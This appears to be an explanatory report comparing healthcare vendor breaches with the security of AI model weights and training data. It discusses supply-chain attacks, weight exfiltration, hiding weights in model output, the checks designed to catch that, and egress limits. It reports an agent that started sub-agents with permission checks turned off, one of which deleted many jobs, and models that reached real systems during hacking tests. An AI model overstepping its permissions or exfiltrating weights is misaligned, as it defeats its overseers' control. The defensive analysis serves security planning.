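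Over the whole period, vendors were involved in 29.5% of breaches, and those breaches accounted for 44.8% of the people affected. (The study's abstract gives 48.8%, but its counts of 285.7 million people out of 637.8 million work out to 44.8%.) The true share is probably higher, because Ignatovski's data appear to leave out the breach at Change Healthcare, a business associate. Adding its 192.7 million people to both counts raises the vendors' share to about 58%.

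The median vendor breach was not much larger than the median breach with no vendor (4,483 people affected against 3,534), but 12.4% of vendor breaches affected 100,000 people or more, compared with 8.2% of the rest. Vendor breaches also involved network servers more often (55.6% against 30.8%), so they look more like the attacks an AI developer has to worry about.

These figures don't show that vendors have worse security than hospitals. The portal records whether a vendor was involved, not whether it was at fault. Vendors reported 993 of the 1,950 vendor breaches themselves, and hospitals, insurers and other covered entities reported the other 957 and named a vendor. Vendors also held far more patient data by 2025 than in 2009, so they would have had more breaches even with unchanged security. Ignatovski had no measure of data volume and could not separate its effect from that of any change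 in security.

Repeated reports may also inflate the count, since several clients may each report the same intrusion into a vendor. Ignatovski removed duplicates only where the organisation's name, the date and the number of people affected all matched, so these reports would stay in the data as separate breaches. Some of the increase since 2020 could therefore come from a few intrusions that many clients reported.

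### How one vendor multiplies the harm

The American Medical Collection Agency (AMCA) collected unpaid medical bills for laboratories across the US. An intruder had access to its payment system from August 2018 to March 2019. In June 2019, Quest Diagnostics told investors that the breach might affect 11.9 million of its patients, and LabCorp put its own figure at about 7.7 million, though nobody had broken into either laboratory's network.

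Quest's billing contractor, Optum360, used AMCA to collect debts, so the data was two contracts away from the company that patients had dealt with. Quest could have checked all its direct suppliers without ever looking at AMCA. AMCA's parent company filed for bankruptcy that same month, which left little money for anyone it had harmed.

Quest said it had not given AMCA any laboratory test results, so the intruder could not take them. A debt collector needs to know who owes money and how much, but it doesn't need test results.

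Pooling data with a vendor does not always increase the average harm. Suppose 100 clinics hold 10,000 records each, and each clinic has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. On average, thieves get 20,000 records a year. If the clinics move all their records to one vendor that also has a 2% chance of a breach, the average is still 20,000, but thieves now get a million records about once every 50 years.

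The average gets worse if the clinics also keep their own copies, as they usually do, or if a store of a million records attracts better attackers than a clinic would. It improves if the vendor is much harder to break into, which is one reason to hire a specialist. Ignatovski's data can't show which effect is larger.

Organisations can also share a weakness without pooling any data. In 2023 the Cl0p ransomware gang used a flaw in MOVEit, a program for sending large files between organisations, to breach hundreds of organisations. The attack affected nearly 100 million people across government, finance and healthcare, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Many of these organisations ran their own copies of MOVEit, so the gang could use the same flaw against each of them. Where a vendor used the program, its clients lost data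 too.

Installing updates promptly could not have stopped the first MOVEit thefts, because the program's maker didn't know about the flaw when the attacks began. An organisation that deleted files from the server as soon as the recipient had them would have lost much less. In Ignatovski's data, vendor breaches' share of people affected peaked at 64.8% in 2023, the year of the MOVEit attacks. The share was 4.8% in 2015, when the attack on the insurer Anthem accounted for most of the total.

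### Four cases at AI companies

At least four public incidents at AI companies involved a supplier, a contractor or a recipient of the model, but only the two oldest exposed weights.

| Case | What got out | Confirmed | Claimed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | The files circulated publicly | Who first posted them |
| A Mistral model, 2024 | Weights, in compressed form | Mistral said a customer's employee leaked them | Little of importance |
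| Mercor, March 2026 | Personal data, and possibly clients' training data | Intruders downloaded personal data | Hackers claimed four terabytes, and developers' training methods may have been included |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model only | Vendors' contractors reached it with an API key | Whether data stolen from Mercor helped them |

### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files online for anyone to download. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it did not name the source.

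In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said it carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its own model. Giving each customer's copy a different watermark could show which customer leaked it and might discourage employees who know about it, but it can't undo the leak.

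Once each company had sent out its weights, their security depended on the most careless recipient. Hospitals have a similar problem with billing firms, but those firms need patient data to do their work, whereas most of a developer's customers can use a model through an API without holding a copy of its weights. The choice is harder for a developer that wants outsiders to study its model's internals. Meta shared LLaMA with researchers partly for that purpose.

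### Mercor and the poisoned software update

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attack on Mercor began with two other pieces of software.

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program send requests to many AI services. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give their understanding of a security breach there. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to scan their code for security problems. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the same environment that it used to publish new versions, and the publishing passwords were stored there where any program could read them. The tampered scanner gave the attackers those passwords.

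On March 24, 2026, the attackers used the passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Once installed, they searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and database logins, and sent what they found to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

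Programmers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). At that rate, there would be about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would be of older, safe versions. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its contractors in June, confirmed that intruders had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded personal information. The notice calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy. Mercor said it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but the intruders may have had access for six days. By March 27, LiteLLM's developers were telling affected users to replace every password and key on their machines immediately. The notice doesn't give the date when Mercor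 did so.

The size of the theft is much less certain. Lapsus$, which also broke into Nvidia in 2022, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to the hackers' claims and court filings, this included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Lapsus$ published samples, so it probably had some of the data, but a group trying to sell stolen data has reason to exaggerate.

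AI developers worried instead that Mercor's files might reveal how they choose training data and how they instruct people to label it, which competitors would like to know. Wired's reporting raised this possibility, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor later said the effect on customer data was limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. That is Mercor's own account, and the company faces several lawsuits over the breach. Meta paused its work with Mercor and then ended it.

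None of these accounts suggests that Mercor held any developer's weights. It had no need for them.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for a general release, so it offered the model to about 40 companies to help them find flaws in their own systems. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor, had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the programme.

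According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If that is right, a breach at one supplier helped outsiders get in through another within weeks. The group used the model on the systems where it was running and did not take a copy, despite the word "leaked" in the article's title.

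Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. Its August 2026 risk report describes what is probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took weights or customer data. The month, model and contractor's role match Bloomberg's story, but the connection to Mercor still depends on Bloomberg's reporting.

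Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, much as Montefiore Medical Center learned from the police that an employee had stolen patient records. The fast response could not limit any damage done before the tip.

The contractors were among about 50,000 people at outside vendors who could use Anthropic's models to write and grade training examples. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapon questions did not run on this traffic. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of what they would have caught. Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

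The company later had one of its models search the saved conversations, about 133 million exchanges, and staff read the most suspicious ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic admitted that its previous risk report had not considered these platforms, which had grown to serve 50,000 people, as a source of risk.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the Mythos access was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access too. A hospital that shares records with a dozen vendors faces a similar risk. Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but that doesn't follow, since the group had a contractor's help and perhaps some luck.

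### Fewer copies and separate clients

Reducing the number of copies helps more with weights than with patient records. If five billing firms each handle a fifth of a hospital's patients, a thief who breaks into one gets a fifth of the records, whereas a thief who breaks into any one of five cloud companies that each hold a developer's weights gets the whole model. If each cloud company has an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%.

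Developers have commercial reasons to add copies of their weights, since they need computing power from several providers to serve their users. Anthropic's August report gives this as one reason weights will become harder to protect, according to a security blogger's reading of it (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). New data centres keep opening, and some providers have better security than others. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), which reduces the ways to reach each copy but not the number of copies.

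When a vendor must hold data, the more useful control is to keep each client's data separate. The vendor gives each client its own storage and encryption keys, so a stolen key opens only that client's files. Ignatovski makes a similar recommendation for healthcare, that hospitals check whether a vendor can access more patient data than its work requires.

Mercor's explanation of why its customers lost little is the best evidence from the AI industry for this control, though nobody outside the company has confirmed it. If customers keep the work on their own platforms, an intruder at the supplier finds much less. The supplier's workers still log in to those platforms, so a thief who steals a worker's login may get some of the data. Separating clients also does little against a flaw like the one in MOVEit, which attackers can exploit on every client's server.

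### Short-lived credentials

The LiteLLM attack is better evidence than the healthcare cases on how to protect the passwords and keys that programs use. LiteLLM's publishing passwords were long-lived, so whoever copied them could keep using them until someone noticed.

LiteLLM has since begun moving to a system without permanent passwords. When its build service is ready to publish, it sends PyPI a signed statement identifying the project. PyPI checks the signature and returns a temporary password that expires within minutes. A program that reads the environment an hour earlier would find no PyPI password to steal. LiteLLM also now separates its testing, scanning and publishing steps, so a tampered scanner would no longer run in the same environment as the publishing tools.

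Short-lived credentials would probably have helped Mercor too, but only partly. The intruders got in on the day of the poisoned release, so they could have used a stolen password before it expired. Over the following days, they would have needed to steal another one or find some other way to stay inside.

### Checking software updates

Some LiteLLM users were safe because they had pinned their software, meaning their systems installed one exact version instead of the latest. Pinning protected everyone who used LiteLLM's official packaged server. An attacker may still be able to replace the files behind a version number, so LiteLLM is moving to a stricter form of pinning for the tools it uses. This checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and the installation fails if even one character has changed.

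LiteLLM also plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. The poisoned releases were available for about 40 minutes, so even a one-day delay would have avoided them. LiteLLM now signs some of its releases so that users can check who published them. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal process, so signing could have exposed them, provided that the attackers couldn't reach the signing key and users checked the signatures.

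Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. The LastPass breach began with software that was more than two years out of date. A developer needs to hold back routine updates but install urgent security fixes quickly, so someone has to tell them apart. Attackers can exploit this by describing a malicious update as an urgent fix.

### Checking vendors' security

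Ignatovski points out that the contracts HIPAA requires between hospitals and their vendors don't guarantee that the safeguards exist, and that many hospitals may be unable to assess a vendor's security themselves. The share of breaches involving vendors did not fall after 2013, when the government gained the power to penalise vendors directly. Ignatovski suggests comparing each vendor's controls with a recognised standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework.

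AI developers should be better able than hospitals to insist on checks. A small hospital has little influence over a national claims processor, but Mercor depends on a few very rich customers, and Meta showed that it was willing to leave. Competition might weaken this advantage, because a developer in a hurry for data may not want to spend weeks inspecting its supplier.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during hacking tests, after an outside testing company's environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on that one setting. It now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment has no internet access, keep API keys outside it, and monitor the model while it runs.

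Those steps are specific and checkable, which makes them more useful than a general promise to keep data secure. But Anthropic wrote them for organisations that test its models. They don't cover the firms that supply its training data, where the April incident happened. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, a later model.

### Why training data is more like patient data

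Many people have to read training data to produce it, just as a nurse, a pharmacist and a billing clerk each need to see part of a patient's record. For example, a doctor writes an answer to a medical question, another doctor grades it, the supplier checks the work, and the developer's engineers decide whether to use it. But nobody outside the developer needs to read its model weights to supply it with anything.

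Some of the strongest protections for weights, such as letting people work only through approved functions, won't work for data labelling, because people have to see the questions they answer. Limits on how much data can leave are also less effective for labelling than for weights, because a competitor might learn more from a few pages of labelling instructions than from thousands of labelled examples.

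AI suppliers also pool clients' data, much as healthcare claims processors do. Mercor worked for several competing developers at once, so an intruder there might learn something about each of them. The lessons from healthcare vendor breaches therefore apply fairly directly to training data. Each supplier should receive only the data it needs, keep clients' data separate, and delete files when the work is finished. This is an inference from healthcare, not a finding about AI suppliers.

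Much of what intruders reportedly took from Mercor was personal information about the people who made the data, such as identity documents and recorded interviews. They face the same risk of identity theft as patients after a hospital breach, and replacing the supplier does not help them.

The comparison is weaker when an attacker wants to change the data instead of stealing it. An intruder in a supplier's systems could add examples that train a model to behave badly, and the developer might not notice. The healthcare register is little help here, because it records improper access to patient data but not whether anyone altered it. Developers can take a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch on arrival and check it again before training. That would catch later changes but not ones made before delivery, so somebody also has to read a sample of the data.

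A developer can only protect the copies it knows about. In The Attack Surface, Bearman suggests that AI companies extend their inventories of internal models to cover training data and proprietary algorithms. The AMCA breach is a reason to list subcontractors too, since a supplier may have hired a smaller firm the developer has never heard of.

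## File size, network limits and encryption

A file of patient records is small enough to leave a hospital's network almost unnoticed. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and RAND expected that size to help the defender because a thief has to move nearly all of them. How much it helps depends on how far the thief can compress the weights, how fast data can leave the network undetected, and how long the thief has before someone notices.

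### How long a copy takes

Let S be the size of the file in bytes, c the compression factor (10 means the thief shrinks the file to a tenth), and B the number of bits per second that can leave unnoticed. A byte is eight bits, so the copying time in seconds is:

t = 8S / (cB)

A theft succeeds if t is shorter than the dwell time, which was nine days at Change Healthcare and 343 days at Anthem.

Suppose an attacker can copy 10 megabits per second out of a hypothetical network unnoticed, roughly the rate of two high-definition video streams. Two terabytes of weights would take about 18.5 days to copy. Copying 79 million records of 2 kilobytes each, about as many as Anthem lost, would take about a day and a half.

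| What the thief copies | Data sent | Copying time | Done within 9 days (Change)? | Done within 343 days (Anthem)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, uncompressed | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | No | Yes |
| Weights, compressed tenfold | 200 gigabytes | 1.9 days | Yes | Yes |
| 79 million patient records | 158 gigabytes | 1.5 days | Yes | Yes |

File size prevents the theft in only one case, when the weights are uncompressed and the intruder has as little time as the attackers at Change. An intruder with as much time as Anthem's could copy the uncompressed weights 18 times. These results hold even after allowing for the time a thief needs to find the files. The Anthem attackers had 56 days between first stealing records and being discovered, and the Change attackers probably had about four.

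File size helps more against partial theft. At this rate, a thief could take a million patient records in the first 27 minutes, but only 0.1% of the weights.

The Change breach suggests that an attacker could exceed the assumed rate of 10 megabits per second. Nebraska alleges that the attacker took terabytes of data, and taking even two terabytes in nine days requires an average of about 21 megabits per second. If the allegation is right, a large company lost as much data as a set of model weights contains and found out only when the attacker deployed the ransomware.

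### Compression

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small open model about 16-fold and found that, after some retraining, it scored only 1.6 points lower on a test of general knowledge. They retrained a larger model much less, and it lost 22 points at about tenfold compression. They estimate that compression could cut the time needed to smuggle out a model the size of GPT-4 from months to days.

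The models in these tests had 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, while the researchers assume GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion. They found signs that bigger models compress better, but for the biggest model, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked afterwards. Tenfold compression of a frontier model is therefore a sensible planning assumption for defenders, and one RAND recommends, but it hasn't been measured.

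Developers can do little to stop a thief from compressing the weights. When the researchers trained a model to resist compression, it became only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The two things developers can control are how fast data can leave and how soon someone notices.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. A developer would have to hold outgoing traffic below about 21 megabits per second for the two-terabyte copy to take more than nine days, or below about 2 megabits per second if the thief compresses the weights tenfold. For the compressed copy to take longer than Anthem's 343 days, the limit would have to be about 54 kilobits per second, the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem.

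A hard limit on outbound data is safer than an alarm, because an alarm depends on how quickly somebody responds. Two terabytes can leave in 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre. A limit also works when the thief encrypts the data first, as the Anthem attackers did, because it depends only on the amount of data sent.

Healthcare breaches provide little evidence on network limits, because patient records are too small for such limits to prevent their theft. On the illustrative figures, the Anthem theft needed an average of only 0.26 megabits per second over 56 days, and a national insurer could not run its business on a connection that slow.

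The Anthem case supports restricting where data can go. A network that blocked all outside destinations except an approved list would have stopped the attackers' uploads to a file-sharing service, though they might have looked for an approved service to misuse.

Anthropic has published more about its network limits than most developers have. In May 2025, it announced "preliminary" controls that could detect and block unusual traffic leaving the systems where it stores weights. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, it had to find out where its data was going, which also helped its security team detect and respond to intrusions.

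In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the limits more modestly, saying they made large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". It didn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't put the actual value of B into the formula. In August, it added that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff have to approve each exception.

The Attack Surface points out that Anthropic enforces its limits at the network level, whereas RAND's SL4 requires hardware to enforce them. An intruder who gains control of the network's settings may be able to raise a software limit, but would need physical access to the equipment to raise a limit built into it.

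### Checking the model's answers for hidden data

A developer can't keep a model offline if it serves the public, because its answers have to reach users. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the answers total about three terabytes, more than the weights in the example. Images, speech and video add far more. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the weights separate from those that produce sound and pictures, so that only text has to leave the most sensitive machines.

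An intruder who controls one of those machines could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Because the machine is supposed to send answers, a limit on traffic volume won't reveal the theft.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking a model's answers by recalculating them. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating the probability of every possible token and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed, so someone with the same model, question and seed should get nearly the same answer.

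The developer keeps a secure log of each question, answer and seed. A separate server, which the intruder doesn't control, picks some of the answers at random and checks whether the model would have generated each token. To hide a message, the intruder has to replace some of the model's tokens, and the check flags the replacements.

Answers with no hidden message sometimes fail to match too. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, and the difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues found that this leaves more than one plausible choice for only about 2% of tokens. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide the message in the choice of those tokens.

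The check was tested on four open-weight models to find the most data any attacker could hide without being flagged. For the largest model, with 30 billion weights, that was under 0.5% of the traffic, and the checker wrongly flagged less than 1% of honest output. This slows theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

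Compression removes much of this gain. If the thief shrinks that model tenfold, copying it out takes 20 days instead of 200. That is more time than the Change attackers had but much less than the Anthem attackers had.

Slowing a theft also helps only if someone is looking for it. Brown and colleagues treat detection as a fixed chance each day. If that chance is 1%, a theft lasting 200 days succeeds about 13% of the time. At the 0.1% they assume for a careful attacker, it succeeds about 82% of the time. But a model that takes most of a year to steal may be out of date by the time the thief has it.

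The check rests on several assumptions. The checking server and the logs must be trustworthy, the intruder must not be able to predict which answers the server will pick, and the intruder must have no other way to get the weights out, such as signals hidden in the timing of answers. The last assumption is the weakest for a developer that stores its weights in many data centres, since a thief could take them without sending them through the answers. The tests also used models far smaller than the best commercial ones.

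Weights are easier to defend than patient records in one respect: a model's output follows from its input closely enough for a second computer to check it. Hospitals have no equivalent check, because nobody can recalculate which records a billing clerk should have sent on a given morning.

If a copy gets out, a watermark can help trace it. Brown and colleagues hid a code in a model's weights to record where and when the copy was made. The code took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training. The researchers didn't test whether a thief who knew about the code could remove it.

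### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Encryption at rest protects stored files, and encryption in transit protects data moving across a network. Both are routine, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends both for model weights. Protecting data in use, while a computer is working on it, is much harder.

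Encryption is most useful when a laptop is lost. Whoever finds it has the disk but not the password that unlocks the key, so they cannot read the patient files. This is why HIPAA's reporting duty exempts properly encrypted data.

Encryption at rest does little to protect a database from an intruder with a valid login. The database software has the key, because staff need to read the records, and it decrypts them for any account with permission, including a stolen one. Encrypting the disks would therefore probably have made little difference at Anthem or Change, where the attackers used stolen logins. Encryption at rest is still necessary, but its main benefit, protecting lost laptops, matters less to developers that keep weights only on servers.

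Like the database, weights must be decrypted for use. To answer a question, chips multiply the weights by numbers representing the user's words, and methods for doing this on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. A popular model answers questions continuously, so its decrypted weights are always in the memory of many machines, and an intruder who controls one of those machines may be able to read them.

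Encrypting the stored weights still slows a thief down, because encrypted data has no patterns for compression to use and the thief has to copy the whole file. In the example, this raises the copying time from 1.9 days to 18.5. The thief also needs the key, but it is typically only 32 bytes long, so an egress limit can't slow its theft. A developer should therefore guard the keys at least as closely as the weights.

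### Secure hardware

Confidential computing tries to protect data in use by decrypting it only inside a sealed part of a chip. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. When the chip starts, it takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that secret. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on a list of approved software, the developer's key server sends the decryption key for the weights in a form that only that chip can open.

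The chip then decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts whatever it sends back to the rest of the computer. An administrator who controls the machine, or a hacker who has taken over the administrator's account, sees only encrypted data. This could matter a great deal for weights that a developer stores in another company's data centre. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

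Today's chips don't provide all of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips rely on a secure area in the computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory and to verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Manufacturers also don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks, which a state might be able to arrange.

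Approved software can also leak data, because an attacker could extract the weights by combining operations that may each be harmless alone. Researchers' restricted interfaces have a similar problem. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the chip check both the individual operations and their order. A developer could instead approve only complete bundles of operations that it has tested together. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it is more work for the developer's engineers.

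Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to press for them while the makers are still designing the chips. Hospitals have had little reason to ask for such hardware, because a patient's record must eventually appear on a screen, where a thief with a doctor's login can read it. Model weights, by contrast, could in principle stay sealed inside the chip.

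### The draft controls for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues combine these measures in their draft standard for SL5. A developer would train its most sensitive models and use them internally on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", which run only software the developer has tested and signed. AI models doing research would run their experiments outside the enclaves.

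Each enclave would have a physical limit on how much data could leave it, and staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted drives. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and links between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic.

The buildings would follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Their entrances would stop one person from slipping in behind another, and shielding would help keep nearby spies from recording the faint radio signals that electronics give off. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

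The limit would make it much harder to train one model across several data centres, because the sites need to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues admit that it may even be impossible. They speculatively suggest that staff could instead carry updates between sites once a day. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a leading state, even with two encryption devices.

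A model on a network with no outside connection also can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to earn more by using their most advanced models for internal research than by serving customers with them. If they are wrong, a developer would have to hold back its best model or serve it from a less secure network, where limits on traffic and checks on the model's answers would matter more.

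The draft also treats a misbehaving AI model as an insider that might try to copy its own weights out. It leaves specific measures against this for later versions, but a physical limit on outgoing data would slow a model as much as it would slow a human thief.

### Software allowlists

The SL5 draft allows only approved software to run where the weights are. Anthropic similarly allows only approved programs to start on its employees' devices. This control, called binary allowlisting, is one of ten that Anthropic listed in February 2026.

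An allowlist, which lets a computer run only approved programs, would probably have blocked the backdoor that let the attackers into Anthem. It wouldn't have stopped the criminals at Change from logging in with a stolen password, though it might have blocked the malware they installed afterwards. It also offers less protection against a malicious update to approved software, like the one to LiteLLM, if whoever approves the new version doesn't notice the change.

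Several of Anthropic's other controls address stolen logins. Only company-approved devices can sign in to systems containing weights, and the most powerful cloud accounts require a new sign-in every hour. Its systems also reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations, so a thief can't run them from home with a stolen login alone. Other rules stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage the company doesn't control.

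Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not skilled state attackers or insiders with access to the weights. According to rud.is, its August 2026 risk report listed the same ten controls but blacked out its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The company also said no frontier developer could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states.

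AI agents weaken allowlists, a problem hospitals have only recently had to deal with. An allowlist approves programs, and a coding agent is an approved program that can do much of what its user can do. The August report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, so the company learned about them only from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this.

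## Required security controls and penalties

Anthropic chose its own ten controls. Hospitals have less choice because the HIPAA Security Rule, a federal regulation, has set out since 2003 what kinds of safeguards they must have for electronic patient records. HHS last revised the rule in 2013 and proposed a much stricter version in January 2025.

### How the Security Rule works

An organisation starts with a risk analysis, a thorough assessment of what could go wrong with the electronic records it holds. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) explains that this means listing the organisation's technology and tracing where patient data enters, moves and stays. The organisation must then reduce the risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. It can consider its size and technical capabilities, the cost of a measure, and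 how likely and serious the danger is. A two-doctor practice can therefore comply with very different security measures from those of a national insurer.

HHS divided the more detailed safeguards into two classes, required and addressable. An organisation must adopt every required safeguard, such as risk analysis. It must adopt an addressable safeguard, such as encrypting stored records, if it decides the measure is reasonable in its circumstances. Otherwise, it must document why not and adopt an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable. A clinic could in principle have neither encryption nor a substitute, as long as it had documented its reasons.

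Nobody approves these decisions in advance. The organisation keeps the paperwork for at least six years, and OCR usually asks for it only after a breach.

In 2016 and 2017 HHS audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates without waiting for breaches. Only 14% of the covered entities and 17% of the business associates were substantially doing the risk analysis the rule requires. At the next step, 94% of covered entities and 88% of business associates failed to manage their risks adequately. The system depends on each organisation choosing safeguards to suit its own risk analysis, and most of those audited hadn't done one properly.

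Vague wording has also made the rule hard to enforce. OCR fined the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas $4.3 million over unencrypted devices, but a federal appeals court threw out the penalty in 2021. The rule required "a mechanism" to encrypt records, and the court held that it did not specify how well the mechanism had to work. Under that reading, even a form that employees sign, promising to encrypt their devices, might count. HHS disagrees with the court's reading but wants to rewrite the text to rule it out.

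### What OCR's penalties amount to

Most OCR cases that end in a payment are settlements. HHS's *Resolution Agreements* explains that in a settlement, the organisation agrees to fix its security and report to HHS, generally for three years, and may also pay. If the two sides can't agree, HHS can impose a fine.

Anthem's $16 million payment in 2018 was almost three times the previous record of $5.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site, but it was a small part of what the breach cost the company. The table combines the costs listed in the insurance regulators' *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* with the legal settlements, which total $179.2 million, according to the HIPAA Journal.

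| What Anthem paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Security improvements | $115 million |
| Settlement of customers' class action | $115 million |
| Credit protection for the people affected | $112 million |
| Settlements with state attorneys general | $48.2 million |
| Notifying the public and the people affected | $31 million |
| Settlement with OCR | $16 million |
| Expert consultants | $2.5 million |
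| Total | About $440 million |

OCR's share was under 4% of the total, or about 20 cents for each person whose data the attackers took. The insurance regulators imposed no fine, reasoning that the money would do more good if Anthem spent it on security and helping customers.

The ransomware settlements of 2026 were much smaller. OCR announced four in April and another in July.

| Organisation | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
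|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Imaging | 244,813 | $375,000 | $1.53 |
| Consociate Health, a benefits administrator | 136,539 | $225,000 | $1.65 |
| OSF Healthcare | 53,907 | $552,250 | $10.24 |
| Axia Women's Health | 37,989 | $320,000 | $8.42 |
| Star Group's employee health plan | 9,316 | $245,000 | $26.30 |

The number of people affected by a breach appears to have little influence on the settlement amount. *Health plan settlement marks OCR’s 20th ransomware enforcement action* (Montague, 2026) describes a health plan that paid $450,000 over a breach affecting more than 10,000 people, in a settlement OCR announced in June. In March, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with MMG Fusion, a vendor whose breach affected 15 million people. MMG paid $10,000, or less than a tenth of a cent per person, according to Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*.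 OCR can consider an organisation's finances, which may explain the difference.

The penalties also come late. Assured Imaging reported its attack in May 2020 and settled in April 2026. OSF discovered a ransomware attack in April 2021 and settled more than five years later. With a similar delay, an AI developer would be penalized after several newer models had replaced the stolen one.

Most organisations that report a large breach never pay OCR anything. HHS lists 19 settlements and fines from January to mid-August 2025, two of which were about patients' access to their own records. Organisations reported 772 large breaches in 2025.

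The settlements can't show that a risk analysis prevents breaches, although OCR's director says that organisations without one often "learn the hard way". OCR found the risk analysis missing or inadequate in all five of the ransomware cases in the table, but the 2016 and 2017 audits suggest that most organisations lacked a proper one whether or not anyone had attacked them. If 86% of organisations lack one, five chosen at random would all lack one almost half the time. OCR has also been running a campaign on risk analysis, so it probably favours cases where that is the problem.

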